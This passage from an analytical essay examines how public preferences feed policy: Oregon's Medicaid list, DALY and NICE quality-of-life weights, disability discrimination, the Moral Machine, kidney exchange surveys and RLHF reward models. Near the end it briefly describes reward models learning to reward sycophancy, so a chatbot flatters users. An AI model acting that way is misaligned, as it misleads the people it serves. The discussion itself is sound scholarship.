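The commissioners started again. They sorted treatments into 17 categories, which they ranked themselves after considering the values people had expressed at public meetings. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that do little for quality of life came last. The commissioners ranked treatments within each category using data on outcomes, then moved items by hand if their positions seemed unreasonable.

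The new list had 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587. The list relied mostly on the moral judgement of commissioners, who could at least explain their reasons. There was less reason to think it represented the public. Of the people who attended the meetings, 56% worked in health care and fewer than 10% had incomes below the poverty line, although the plan was for the poor.

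Oregon needed federal permission, which the Department of Health and Human Services refused on 3 August 1992. Terdal (2024) reproduces the department's analysis in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. The department found considerable evidence that the ranking treated a disabled person's life as less valuable than other people's, which would conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act. It said that the telephone survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". Oregon's commission had itself reported that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than did people who hadn't.

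Oregon's lawyers accepted that the survey allowed bias into the list but said that its effect was limited. The Office of Technology Assessment also concluded that the measured benefit of treatments had little influence on their final order. The department replied with the state's own statistical analysis, which showed that replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one of them 161. These findings are compatible, because about five-sixths of the list would have moved fewer than 30 places. But even a small move matters to a patient if it takes her treatment below line 587.

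The department also objected to the commissioners' judgements. The commissioners had adjusted the list to reflect "quality of life" and "ability to function", which favours treatments that restore independence over treatments for people who will remain disabled. Replacing the survey with discussion therefore hadn't removed the problem.

Oregon ranked the treatments again without the data from its public survey. The federal government approved the plan in March 1993, on condition that the state also stop favouring treatments that leave patients free of symptoms. More than 100,000 people gained insurance in the programme's first years. The public could see which treatments the state had refused to fund and could argue about them.

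### The DALY's disability weights

The World Bank faced a similar problem on a larger scale. Its 1993 report on health recommended which services poor countries should pay for first, and for this it needed to compare diseases that kill with diseases that disable. It used a new measure, the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, developed by the physician Christopher Murray and the epidemiologist Alan Lopez. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life:

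DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × disability weight)

The weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, the reverse of QALY weights. In 1995 Murray's team brought a small panel of health professionals, with no members of the public, to Geneva to value 22 conditions, including blindness, deafness and paraplegia.

The panel answered two kinds of person trade-off question. One asked how many people with a condition would have to gain a year of life for the benefit to equal an extra year for 1,000 healthy people. The other asked how many people would have to be cured of the condition to match that same benefit. Blindness received a weight of about 0.6, which implies that extending the lives of 2,500 blind people by a year (1,000 ÷ 0.4) or curing about 1,667 people of blindness (1,000 ÷ 0.6) is as good as extending the lives of 1,000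 healthy people by a year.

If a participant's two answers implied different weights, she had to change one or both until the weights matched. Murray defended this as a way to make people confront the consequences of their views. The panel discussed the answers at length, so the weights could more plausibly be considered moral judgements than replies to a telephone survey could.

Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord objected to the procedure in *The value of DALY life* (1999). Nord favoured person trade-offs, but not ones that asked how many disabled people's lives are worth 1,000 healthy people's lives. That question led to the QALY trap. A panel member who said that 1,000 blind people's lives were worth just as much gave blindness a weight of 0, which implied that curing it had no value. She might also have thought that curing blindness was valuable. Holding both beliefs is one of the most common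 moral views about disability, but the rules forced her to give one of them up.

The researchers also used the weights to report how much harm each disease does, although the panel had judged how to divide benefits between people. A panel member who put saving lives first because rescue is urgent would lower the estimated burden of blindness, even if she thought blindness was a terrible loss.

### Asking who is healthier

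For the 2010 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, researchers changed both the question and who answered it. Joshua Salomon and his colleagues reported the results in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which one was healthier. The researchers valued 220 health states across the surveys. As in other discrete choice experiments, they used a statistical model to estimate the distances between states from how respondents' answers were split.

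These comparisons don't show how far any state is from death. Some internet respondents therefore also judged whether a programme that prevented 1,000 rapid deaths would produce more health for the population than one that prevented a larger number of cases of a lifelong illness. If they split evenly at 5,000 cases, the illness had a weight of about 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2. This resembles the earlier person trade-off, but the respondent judges how much health each programme produces, not which programme should get the money.

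The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to 0.195. Preventing a year of blindness now averts about a third as many DALYs as before, although life hadn't become any easier for blind people. Much of the change must come from the question respondents were asked. A blind person can be fit, free of pain and likely to live a long time, so respondents may reasonably say that she is fairly healthy and still think that blindness is a great loss.

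The old weight represented a panel's view of how much helping people with a condition should count. The new one represents how far the public thinks the condition reduces health, which is closer to a description. Respondents didn't have to judge whose life is worth more, and their answers were similar in most of the countries. But a ministry that funds whatever averts the most DALYs now needs a separate argument that it ought to prevent lost health rather than lost well-being or opportunity. A blind woman who can't find work, for example, has lost opportunity even though the public considers her healthy.

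Nord later objected that the meaning of "healthier" is unclear, so the question may hide value judgements instead of removing them. The results also depended heavily on how conditions were described. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 in the 2010 study to 0.215 in the next round, after researchers rewrote the description, and this sixfold rise can't reflect a change in how healthy deaf people are.

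### How NICE's weights moved

NICE's official policy is to use the public's preferences, so it couldn't rely on a panel. It replaced the weights based on fieldwork from 1993 with a new set based on 1,200 interviews about lives that respondents imagined living themselves. In *Better data for better decisions*, Sophie Cooper, a scientific adviser at NICE, writes that the new set reflects what people today consider important about their health.

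The value of the worst state hardly moved, from −0.594 to −0.567, but values between the extremes changed much more. Biz and colleagues report that the average across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. One reason is that the old set's extra deduction for any problem at its worst level applied to 211 of the 243 states. When the researchers converted the values used in past appraisals to the new scale, nearly all of them rose, and low values rose more than high ones, so most states ended up closer to full health and to one another.

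The relative importance of different problems changed too. According to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, by the health economics research organisation OHE, anxiety or depression and trouble with usual activities now count for relatively more, and problems with mobility and self-care for relatively less. Pain still counts most. OHE warns that changes in the questionnaire and the interviews may explain part of this, so the difference between the two sets can't be attributed simply to thirty years of changing public opinion.

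The new scale can reduce the QALYs gained from one drug and increase those gained from another, even though the patients and the drugs' effects are the same. In an invented example, the value of a poor state of health rises from 0.50 to 0.65 and that of a better state from 0.70 to 0.775. A drug that moves patients from the poor state to the better one for ten years used to yield 2 QALYs (10 × 0.20) and now yields 1.25 (10 × 0.125). A drug that adds two years in the better state used to yield 1.4 QALYs (2 × 0.70) and now yields 1.55 (2 × 0.775).

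Biz and colleagues looked for this effect in 39 decisions that NICE had published between 2016 and 2024. They kept everything in the economic models the same except the weights. NICE's evidence review gives the median changes:

| Kind of medicine | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer medicines | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other medicines that extend life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
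| Other medicines that do not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The cost per QALY changes by a different percentage from the benefit because the benefit is the divisor. If a medicine's benefit falls by 37% and its cost stays the same, each QALY costs about 1.59 times as much (1 ÷ 0.63). All the cancer medicines became better value, and all the medicines in the last group became worse value. Among the other medicines that extend life, seven of the eleven decisions became more favourable and four became less favourable.

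The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to cover different kinds of treatment rather than at random. The 59% rise is therefore an uncertain estimate for any particular medicine, because the effect depends on which problems that medicine relieves. But the weights easily explain the direction of the change, which would probably be the same in a larger sample.

### People with chronic and disabling conditions

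The medicines that lost value in the sample treated migraine, ulcerative colitis, plaque psoriasis, sleep apnoea and several other conditions. For its equality assessment, NICE then searched 214 recent appraisals for more treatments that don't affect how long people live, and found some for multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles. NICE concluded that the change is likely to have a disproportionate adverse impact on some disabled people, and recognised "the potential for indirect discrimination". Other disabled people stand to gain. For example, treatments became better value for pulmonary fibrosis and for cancer, which counts as a disability in British equality law.

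NICE adopted the weights anyway, because it thinks they measure health benefits more accurately. To reduce the harm, it promised to train its committees and remind them of the flexibility they already have. A committee can accept a higher cost for a treatment that reduces health inequalities, and it can use another questionnaire if there is evidence that the EQ-5D works badly for a condition. This flexibility may help particular groups if committees choose to use it, but it leaves the new weights unchanged.

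NICE doesn't expect many patients to lose access. Most medicines in the worst-affected group add only a small fraction of a QALY, so a modest price cut could restore their value for money. The forecast relies partly on confidential prices, which outsiders can't check. Lamb (2026) is less confident in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. He writes for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, which examined 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions on them. The industry benefits from higher prices, but the association and NICE agree about which kinds of medicine lose out. NICE confirmed the change only on 27 August 2026 and planned to apply it just to new evaluations, so there is little evidence yet of what committees will do.

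"More accurate" is a fair description if it means a better estimate of what British adults say they would give up for their own health. The new survey is recent, and independent experts checked its data at several stages. As evidence of well-being, it has the usual weakness that most respondents haven't lived in the health states they judge. NICE's statements about what "society" values can also make the survey sound like a judgement about fairness between patients, which it isn't.

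OHE describes a case in which two sets of public preferences conflict. When researchers ask how a health system should treat people at the end of life, many respondents would put improving quality of life ahead of extending life. The new weights tend to favour extending life, because they come from questions about what respondents want for themselves. Neither result is mistaken, but NICE can't satisfy both sets of preferences with the same calculation.

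NICE already makes a separate adjustment for fairness. It multiplies the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients stand to lose a large amount or share of their future health without it. This adjustment didn't offset the effect of the new weights. Across 57 decisions, the multiplier changed in only two, and in both it fell from 1.7 to 1.2, because most chronically ill patients now have higher scores and so appear to lose less health.

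### The separate rise in the threshold

In April 2026, a few months before the new weights, NICE also raised the usual range of costs it accepts for each QALY from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000, as it had announced in December (NICE, 2025). Ministers chose these figures, partly to support the pharmaceutical industry, and did not take them from a survey. NICE's chief executive said it was right for the government to decide how much a tax-funded service spends. NICE expects the higher range to allow three to five more approvals a year.

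The weights determine how many QALYs a treatment yields, and the threshold determines how much the health service will normally pay for one, so the two changes can offset each other. A migraine drug that cost £20,000 per QALY under the old weights would cost about £31,800 after the median increase for its group, which is above the old threshold range but within the new one. A drug that cost £25,000 per QALY would rise to about £39,700, which is above both ranges. Even if NICE approves the first drug in 2027, the new weights may still have harmed people with migraine.

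The threshold also has a different kind of authority from the weights, because the public can hold ministers responsible for the budget and vote them out. No voter chose a weight of −0.567 for the worst state, and NICE presents it as a finding about what people prefer, not as a decision.

### Do QALYs discriminate against disabled people?

Officials in Oregon objected that the survey made disabled people's lives look too bad, while some disabled people in England may lose out because the new weights make their lives look better. Both complaints can be right. If a condition has a weight of w, an extra year of life with the condition is worth w, and curing it for a year adds 1 − w. Raising w from 0.50 to 0.65 therefore makes keeping these patients alive count for 30% more and curing them count for 30% less.

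The value of saving a disabled person's life and the value of fully relieving the disability always add up to 1, so no survey can raise both. Using patients' own weights, which tend to be somewhat higher than the public's, would usually favour disabled people who need life-saving treatment and disadvantage those who need relief. The dispute is therefore about more than healthy people's prejudices, because a health service that used the same weight for both purposes would face this conflict even if respondents were perfectly informed.

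In *The QALY is ableist* (2022), Paul Schneider objects that value sets give some health states a weight below 0, so a treatment that keeps someone alive in such a state counts as a loss. Ten more years in the worst EQ-5D-5L state count as −5.67 QALYs. Taken literally, this means the treatment should not be given even if it were free and the patient wanted to live. Schneider points out that most patients in very poor health consider their lives well worth living, and that the negative number comes from members of the public imagining the state.

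Defenders can answer, probably correctly, that NICE appraises treatments for groups of patients, whose average weight is rarely below 0, and that no committee would refuse a free treatment on these grounds. But committees would then have to ignore the method in exactly the cases where its result is most alarming. A better defence is that some people find life in terrible pain worse than death, and a scale that stopped at 0 couldn't measure how much they gain from relief. That justifies using negative numbers when a treatment relieves the pain, but not using them against a patient who wants to stay alive, because her wish is much better evidence of her life's value to her than a stranger's time trade-off.

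Another common reply is that QALYs treat everyone equally, since a QALY counts the same whoever receives it. Disabled people also benefit when quality of life counts. If a health service looked only at survival, a drug that prevents migraine would have no value. This is a good reason to count quality of life, but it doesn't show that counting QALYs equally is the right kind of equality. Someone who thinks that disabled and healthy people have an equal claim to survive will still object.

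The claim that people would have accepted the rule before they knew what illnesses they would get also gives it little support, because someone born with muscular dystrophy never had the same chance of benefiting from the rule as a healthy person.

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that evaluates drug prices, publishes an alternative measure alongside QALYs. It gives every added year of life the same weight, 0.851, which is roughly the average for the general population. It still counts improvements in quality of life during the years patients would have lived anyway. Ten extra years are worth 8.51 whether or not the patient is disabled, which removes the discrimination. But a drug that adds ten years in severe pain also scores 8.51, the same as one that adds ten years without pain, and patients would certainly care about that difference.

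Changing the weights can't remove every conflict between efficiency and equality. The legal scholar Peters argues that measures of effectiveness put people at a disadvantage if their conditions are hard to treat, as well as if their quality of life is low. Suppose an operation saves 80% of otherwise healthy patients but only 40% of those who also have a lung disease. A hospital that wants to save the most lives will prioritise the first group, even if it values every life equally and has never used a survey.

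### Limits in American law

Congress has responded by restricting how officials may use the numbers. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute to compare treatments, but forbade it to use a cost per QALY as a threshold to decide which care is cost-effective or recommended. The act also bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using such measures as a threshold for coverage or payment. Medicare therefore can't adopt a threshold like NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

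When Congress allowed Medicare to negotiate some drug prices in 2022, it barred negotiators from using research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending the life of someone who is not. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule forbidding organisations that receive its money, such as hospitals and state Medicaid programmes, from denying or limiting care on the basis of any measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. That year the House of Representatives also passed a broader ban on QALYs in federal health programmes, but the Senate did not.

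These laws allow researchers to calculate QALYs, but they reject the bridging premise that officials ought to spend less on keeping disabled people alive because the public gives their disability a low weight. Rejecting that premise answers the complaint against Oregon's first plan much better than the complaint against NICE's new weights. A measure could count every added year of life equally, as the 2024 rule requires, and still undervalue a drug that relieves psoriasis or migraine.

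In 2024, Oregon adopted its own ban on using QALYs to rank treatments on its list. Terdal, who had researched the subject for the federal National Council on Disability, supported the bill by sending legislators the 1992 refusal. The law removed one method of comparing a treatment that saves a few lives with one that relieves many people's pain, but the state's commissioners still had to decide which to rank higher.

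## Should public moral preferences be screened before they guide policy?

Oregon's law forbids a calculation, regardless of what the public thinks of the results. A less drastic option is to keep consulting the public but discard answers that come from prejudice or error. EQ-5D surveys leave out patients' sex and income, so respondents have little chance to favour men over women or rich over poor. An online experiment about driverless cars, by contrast, asked about such features directly, and millions of people answered.

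### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, researchers launched the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session has 13 dilemmas, in which the car can stay on course or swerve. Either way, it kills one to five characters from a cast of 20 that includes a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

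The dilemmas vary nine factors at once: the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car has to swerve. A single answer therefore doesn't show which factor mattered. But the website combines the factors at random, so researchers can estimate how much each one changes a group's chance of survival on average. They call this the average marginal component effect. For age:

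effect = share of choices that spare the young − share that spare the old = 0.49

Visitors spared the young and let the old die in about 74.5% of these choices and did the reverse in the other 25.5%, an effect of 0.49. The effect would be almost the same, 0.5, if half the visitors always saved the young and the other half ignored age. So the observed effect doesn't show that most visitors cared about age, or that they valued a child's life at some multiple of an older person's.

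Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high social status. Awad and colleagues explain in the supplement that the status result compares executives with homeless people, and add that they don't endorse valuing some people above others. The preference for high-status people was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Both that preference and the preference for the young were stronger in Latin America than in East Asia.

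Visitors chose to take part, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. Among the roughly 493,000 who answered questions about themselves, no group defined by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. This makes the skewed sample less worrying, but people who would never visit such a website might still disagree.

### Offering equality as an answer

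Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine found preferences for inequality because it gave people no direct way to choose equality. They divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to say whom cars should kill, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. By the Moral Machine's measure, those answers would give sex an effect of about 0.75 (0.877 − 0.123). The other group could also say that cars should treat both equally. In that group, 97.9% chose equal treatment for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people.

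In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers pointed out that the two unequal options mentioned killing and the equal one didn't. They suggested that an option to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate and much less popular. Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. The exception was that 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who were obeying the law.

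The original team also had unpublished data from more than 585,000 visitors who set a slider for each factor after finishing their dilemmas. Visitors could express indifference by moving a slider to the middle. Most still favoured the young, but on social status the most common answer was equal treatment. The status result is more convincing because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which biased the test somewhat against equality. The two teams' evidence conflicts on age, but both found that people who favour executives in a forced choice don't want cars to favour them.

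### The German rule

Germany had already taken a different approach. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an ethics commission, whose fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers (Technical University of Munich, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*). The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published its rules more than a year before the Moral Machine's results appeared. When an accident is unavoidable, its ninth rule prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, sex, and physical or mental constitution.

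The rule matches what most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted and conflicts with what Moral Machine visitors chose, most sharply over age. But its justification doesn't depend on either survey. If people have equal worth, a car shouldn't rank them, even if 90% of the public wanted it to. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers may overrule the public's preference for sparing children, but warn that they will have to explain why and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

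### Laundering preferences

A government that wants to use public preferences without adopting public prejudices could try to filter those preferences first. Harsanyi excluded mistaken preferences from the social good by replacing the preferences people actually show with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded sadism, envy and malice, arguing that we consider other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

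In 1986 the political philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". He contrasted it with constitutional rights, which limit the decisions a majority can make but leave its preferences as they are. He also thought people launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. A man who would vote for a road through a poor district to shorten his drive to work may not want to give that reason at a public meeting.

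Many objectionable preferences involve neither malice nor a factual mistake. Suppose a survey respondent spares an executive over a homeless man because she thinks the executive contributes more to society. She may wish the homeless man well, and she may even be right about their contributions. To discard her answer, an official needs the moral premise that a person's contribution doesn't affect his claim to be rescued. If another respondent spares a child because the child has more years to live, an official who keeps that answer is assuming that remaining years do affect a person's claim. The official therefore has to decide which features matter before choosing a filter, even though the survey was supposed to help with that decision.

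Officials can reduce the problem by letting the public decide what to screen out. Bigman and Gray's equality option, for example, lets people say that a feature shouldn't count. It wouldn't have helped much where people considered their prejudices respectable, as in the United States in 1958, when most Americans disapproved of interracial marriage. Screening out only the effects of wording, mood or misunderstanding relies on fewer moral assumptions, but it leaves every settled prejudice in place.

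### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) accept that a filter needs moral theory. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, they adapt Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which usually starts from one thinker's judgements and can revise both judgements and principles. In CREP, they start from the public's judgements and seek a defensible policy, so they don't try to settle which moral theory is true.

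Researchers first screen the survey data for reliability. They check that the sample represents the population, that respondents understood the question and had time to think, and that the answers don't depend on wording or order. They also compare what people say with what they do. For instance, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do so. These figures are hard to compare, because women who choose to have the test may differ from those who answer the survey.

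Savulescu and colleagues think the Moral Machine's preference for the young passes this screening. The sample was skewed, but the preference appeared in every demographic group, whether visitors saw pictures or read descriptions. However, when Bigman and Gray changed the available answers rather than the presentation, most people chose equal treatment. The slider data support the preference, but given this conflict, we can say only that it may be robust.

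Next, the deliberators compare the preference with the main moral theories. Utilitarians would usually save the young, who have more well-being ahead of them. Contractualists ask which rule people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be the younger or the older person, and would probably favour the young too. Kantians, as Savulescu and colleagues interpret them, would refuse to distinguish between young and old, as the German commission did.

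One study complicates the contractualist answer. Participants had to decide which of two infants to save when there weren't enough resources for both. They favoured the infant with the longer life expectancy if the difference was large, but tended to toss a coin if one would live to 40 and the other to 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car might similarly save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

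Finally, citizens' juries deliberate about the options where possible, and then policymakers, advised by ethicists, lawyers and scientists, draw up a proposal for the normal democratic process. Savulescu and colleagues leave the question of age to further deliberation and research.

Under CREP, public opinion can influence the result only when at least one serious theory supports it. If the survey had found that people everywhere preferred to save the old, CREP would have dismissed that preference, because utilitarians and contractualists would still favour the young and Kantians would still reject any distinction. CREP also dismisses the actual preference for saving women, because all three theories reject sex as a reason. For age, public opinion could help decide between favouring the young and ignoring age altogether.

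That is a real but small contribution, and the exact size of the effect hardly matters, since a figure of 0.4 would have led to the same discussion as 0.49. Savulescu and colleagues also admit that they have no set method for cases where some theories support a popular view and others don't, although public opinion could matter most in these cases. They suggest, among other things, giving more weight to theories that capture the public's views.

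The result also depends on which theories the deliberators include. Two of the three theories above support favouring the young, but adding strict egalitarianism, which would give everyone an equal chance of survival, produces a tie. Savulescu and colleagues prefer theories that have survived decades of criticism by philosophers. This keeps out popular bigotry but leaves most of the screening to philosophers.

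The philosopher John Harris would go further and ignore the survey. He called the Moral Machine work "useless", and thought it outrageous that mere preferences might decide who lives. Savulescu and colleagues answer that philosophers disagree with one another, that their theories also rest on intuitions, and that wording can influence those intuitions as it does other people's. Ignoring the public would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". This is a good reason to let the public's judgements challenge a theory, but it doesn't give them authority when the theory has a better argument.

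### A more modest use

In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an essay in Behavioral Scientist, the Moral Machine's creators write that nobody should turn the preferences they collected directly into policy or code them into cars. They want policymakers to know what the public thinks in order to anticipate its reaction and explain unpopular decisions.

Preference data used only to predict behaviour need no moral screening. An official who wants to know how many people a policy will anger has to count those who are angry for bad reasons. The prediction may still be poor, since people don't always want to buy what they approve of. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey by members of the same team in which 76% of participants said that cars should save the most lives. When participants rated their willingness to buy on a scale from 1 to 100, a car that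 would protect them and their families scored 50, and one that would sacrifice them scored 19.

The creators also suggest using public preferences as a tiebreaker when experts disagree. They note that the German commission both recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries and prohibited offsetting victims against one another. A survey could help a government choose between these principles. But then the preferences would help decide who dies, and the government would again need a reason to count some of them and not others. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo and Möck (2024) defend the experiment against some of its critics. They agree that its methods have limits but think regulators should consider what the public prefers.

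Some later research uses the results without screening. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures an AI model's alignment with people by the distance between its nine effects and those of Moral Machine visitors. By this measure, a model that matched the visitors on eight factors but ignored social status would be less aligned than one that also favoured executives. The visitors' slider settings suggest that many would prefer the first model.

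*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses national scores, including those for status, as a standard for auditing robots. The scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. Japan's score of 0.00 for saving more people therefore shows only that Japanese visitors had the weakest such preference among the 117 countries ranked. They may still have preferred to save more people.

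### Who should get a kidney?

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing but incompatible donor. Kidney exchanges use algorithms to match these pairs so that each patient receives a kidney from someone else's donor. A committee often sets the weights that the algorithm uses. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to learn the weights from the public instead, and also asked the public which patient characteristics should count.

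The researchers first asked 100 people to list features of patients that a policy morally ought to consider and features that it ought not to. Age appeared 80 times among the features to consider and 10 times among those not to consider. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, appeared 53 times and 5 times, and general health 44 times and 9 times. The researchers kept these three features and left out race, which most people considered unacceptable.

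Another 289 people then compared every pair of eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Participants chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94.0% of this patient's comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches:

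chance that people choose A over B = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

The top patient scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 81% of people would choose the first (1 ÷ 1.236). This doesn't imply that saving the first patient is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues recognise this, and their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties. Participants had never said whether one young patient should come before two old ones, so the scores can't show which they would prefer.

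In simulations, the new algorithm matched the highest-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked kind. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993 made very little difference, so the policy needs only a ranking, which people seem able to give.

The public's filter excluded race but kept age, a criterion that the German commission's rule for cars forbids. It also kept past drinking, which participants weighed more heavily than cancer in remission. Participants may have thought that heavy drinkers would do worse after a transplant, which doctors can check. But if they thought that drinkers deserved less help, the filter kept a judgement about blame that a hospital may have good reason to reject. Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange should also involve patients, donors and medical staff.

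Surveys can also avoid asking about patients' personal features. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asks people to weigh six aims of a whole transplant system, including the average number of life years gained per donated heart and the share of waiting patients who survive a year. Respondents don't have to compare a drinker with a non-drinker, so they can't directly express a prejudice against either. But the researchers identified the aims with clinical experts, so much of the moral screening took place before the survey began.

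Surveys about who should get a kidney also confirm that the results depend on which answers are offered. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), 60 people had to choose between two patients, while 62 others could also choose to flip a coin. The totals for the two groups differed, even when the researchers counted each coin flip as half a vote for each patient. People who would prefer to flip a coin therefore don't simply choose at random when a survey forces them to decide.

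AI models can hide such indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) took kidney dilemmas that people had already answered and gave them to language models from 2024 and 2025. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority for that dilemma, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers, depending on the model. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option. A hospital that consulted one of them might not realise that the public was divided.

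### Do people give the same answer again?

Asking each survey question once doesn't show whether a judgement is settled or passing. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the same kidney dilemmas in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which recruited 82 people, participants chose the same patient at least 99% of the time in dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, but departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time in controversial ones. Careless clicks explain little of this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

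Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 404 people in *Moral Change or Noise?* Over three to five sessions, participants changed their answers to repeated dilemmas 6% to 20% of the time on average. They changed more often when they found a dilemma difficult and when they considered more of the patients' features. AI models trained on the least stable participants' answers were worse at predicting those participants' other choices, with an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable participants in one comparison.

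Unstable answers affect survey totals less than predictions about individuals. Suppose that 70% of people really favour patient A, and that everyone has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer. A large survey would then find about 66% in favour of A (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), so A would still rank first. But if changes tend to go in one direction, for example because people grow tired and stop considering some features, a larger sample won't correct the result.

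CREP's first stage would discard answers that depend on fatigue or mood, but this isn't a purely technical task. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices alone why people had changed their minds. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. A man who considers patients' waiting time in the first session and ignores it in the fourth may be tired, in which case the earlier answer is probably a better guide to his values. Or he may have thought about it and decided that waiting time doesn't matter, in which case the later answer is better. To find out, researchers would have to ask for his reasons and then judge whether they are good enough to count.

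## Whose preferences should an AI system combine, and what would the result mean?

AI developers also learn from people's choices. They pay people to choose among a chatbot's answers, usually without asking why, then train it to give more answers of the kind people choose. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the leading AI companies' main strategy for aligning language models with human values.

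### From ratings to rewards

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, which doesn't teach it to be helpful or to refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore have it write several answers to the same request and ask raters to choose between them, two at a time. They use the raters' choices to build a reward model, a second AI model that scores any answer with a single number. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

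The numbers usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, which also produced the scores for kidney patients. If r is an answer's reward and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, then:

chance that a rater chooses A over B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose 70% of raters choose A. Dividing the chance of A by the chance of B and taking the natural logarithm gives the difference in reward:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

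Only the gap between two rewards has meaning, since adding 10 to every reward would leave the predictions unchanged. If 70% of raters also choose B over a third answer, C, the gap between A and C is about 1.69, and the model predicts that 84% would choose A over C. Developers can test that prediction by asking more raters.

So far, 0.85 only forecasts raters' choices, but training the chatbot turns that forecast into a goal. With enough training, the chatbot will give answer A nearly every time, although 30% of raters would have chosen B. It will also learn raters' weaknesses. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, warn that reward models built from millions of judgements can pick up unintended biases, such as rewarding sycophancy. If raters like flattery, a reward model that scores it highly forecasts their choices accurately but is a bad guide to what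 a chatbot ought to tell someone with a hopeless business plan. To defend the goal, a developer needs a bridging premise, for example that the answers raters choose are good for users.

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still treat raters' choices as the goal.

### What pooling hides

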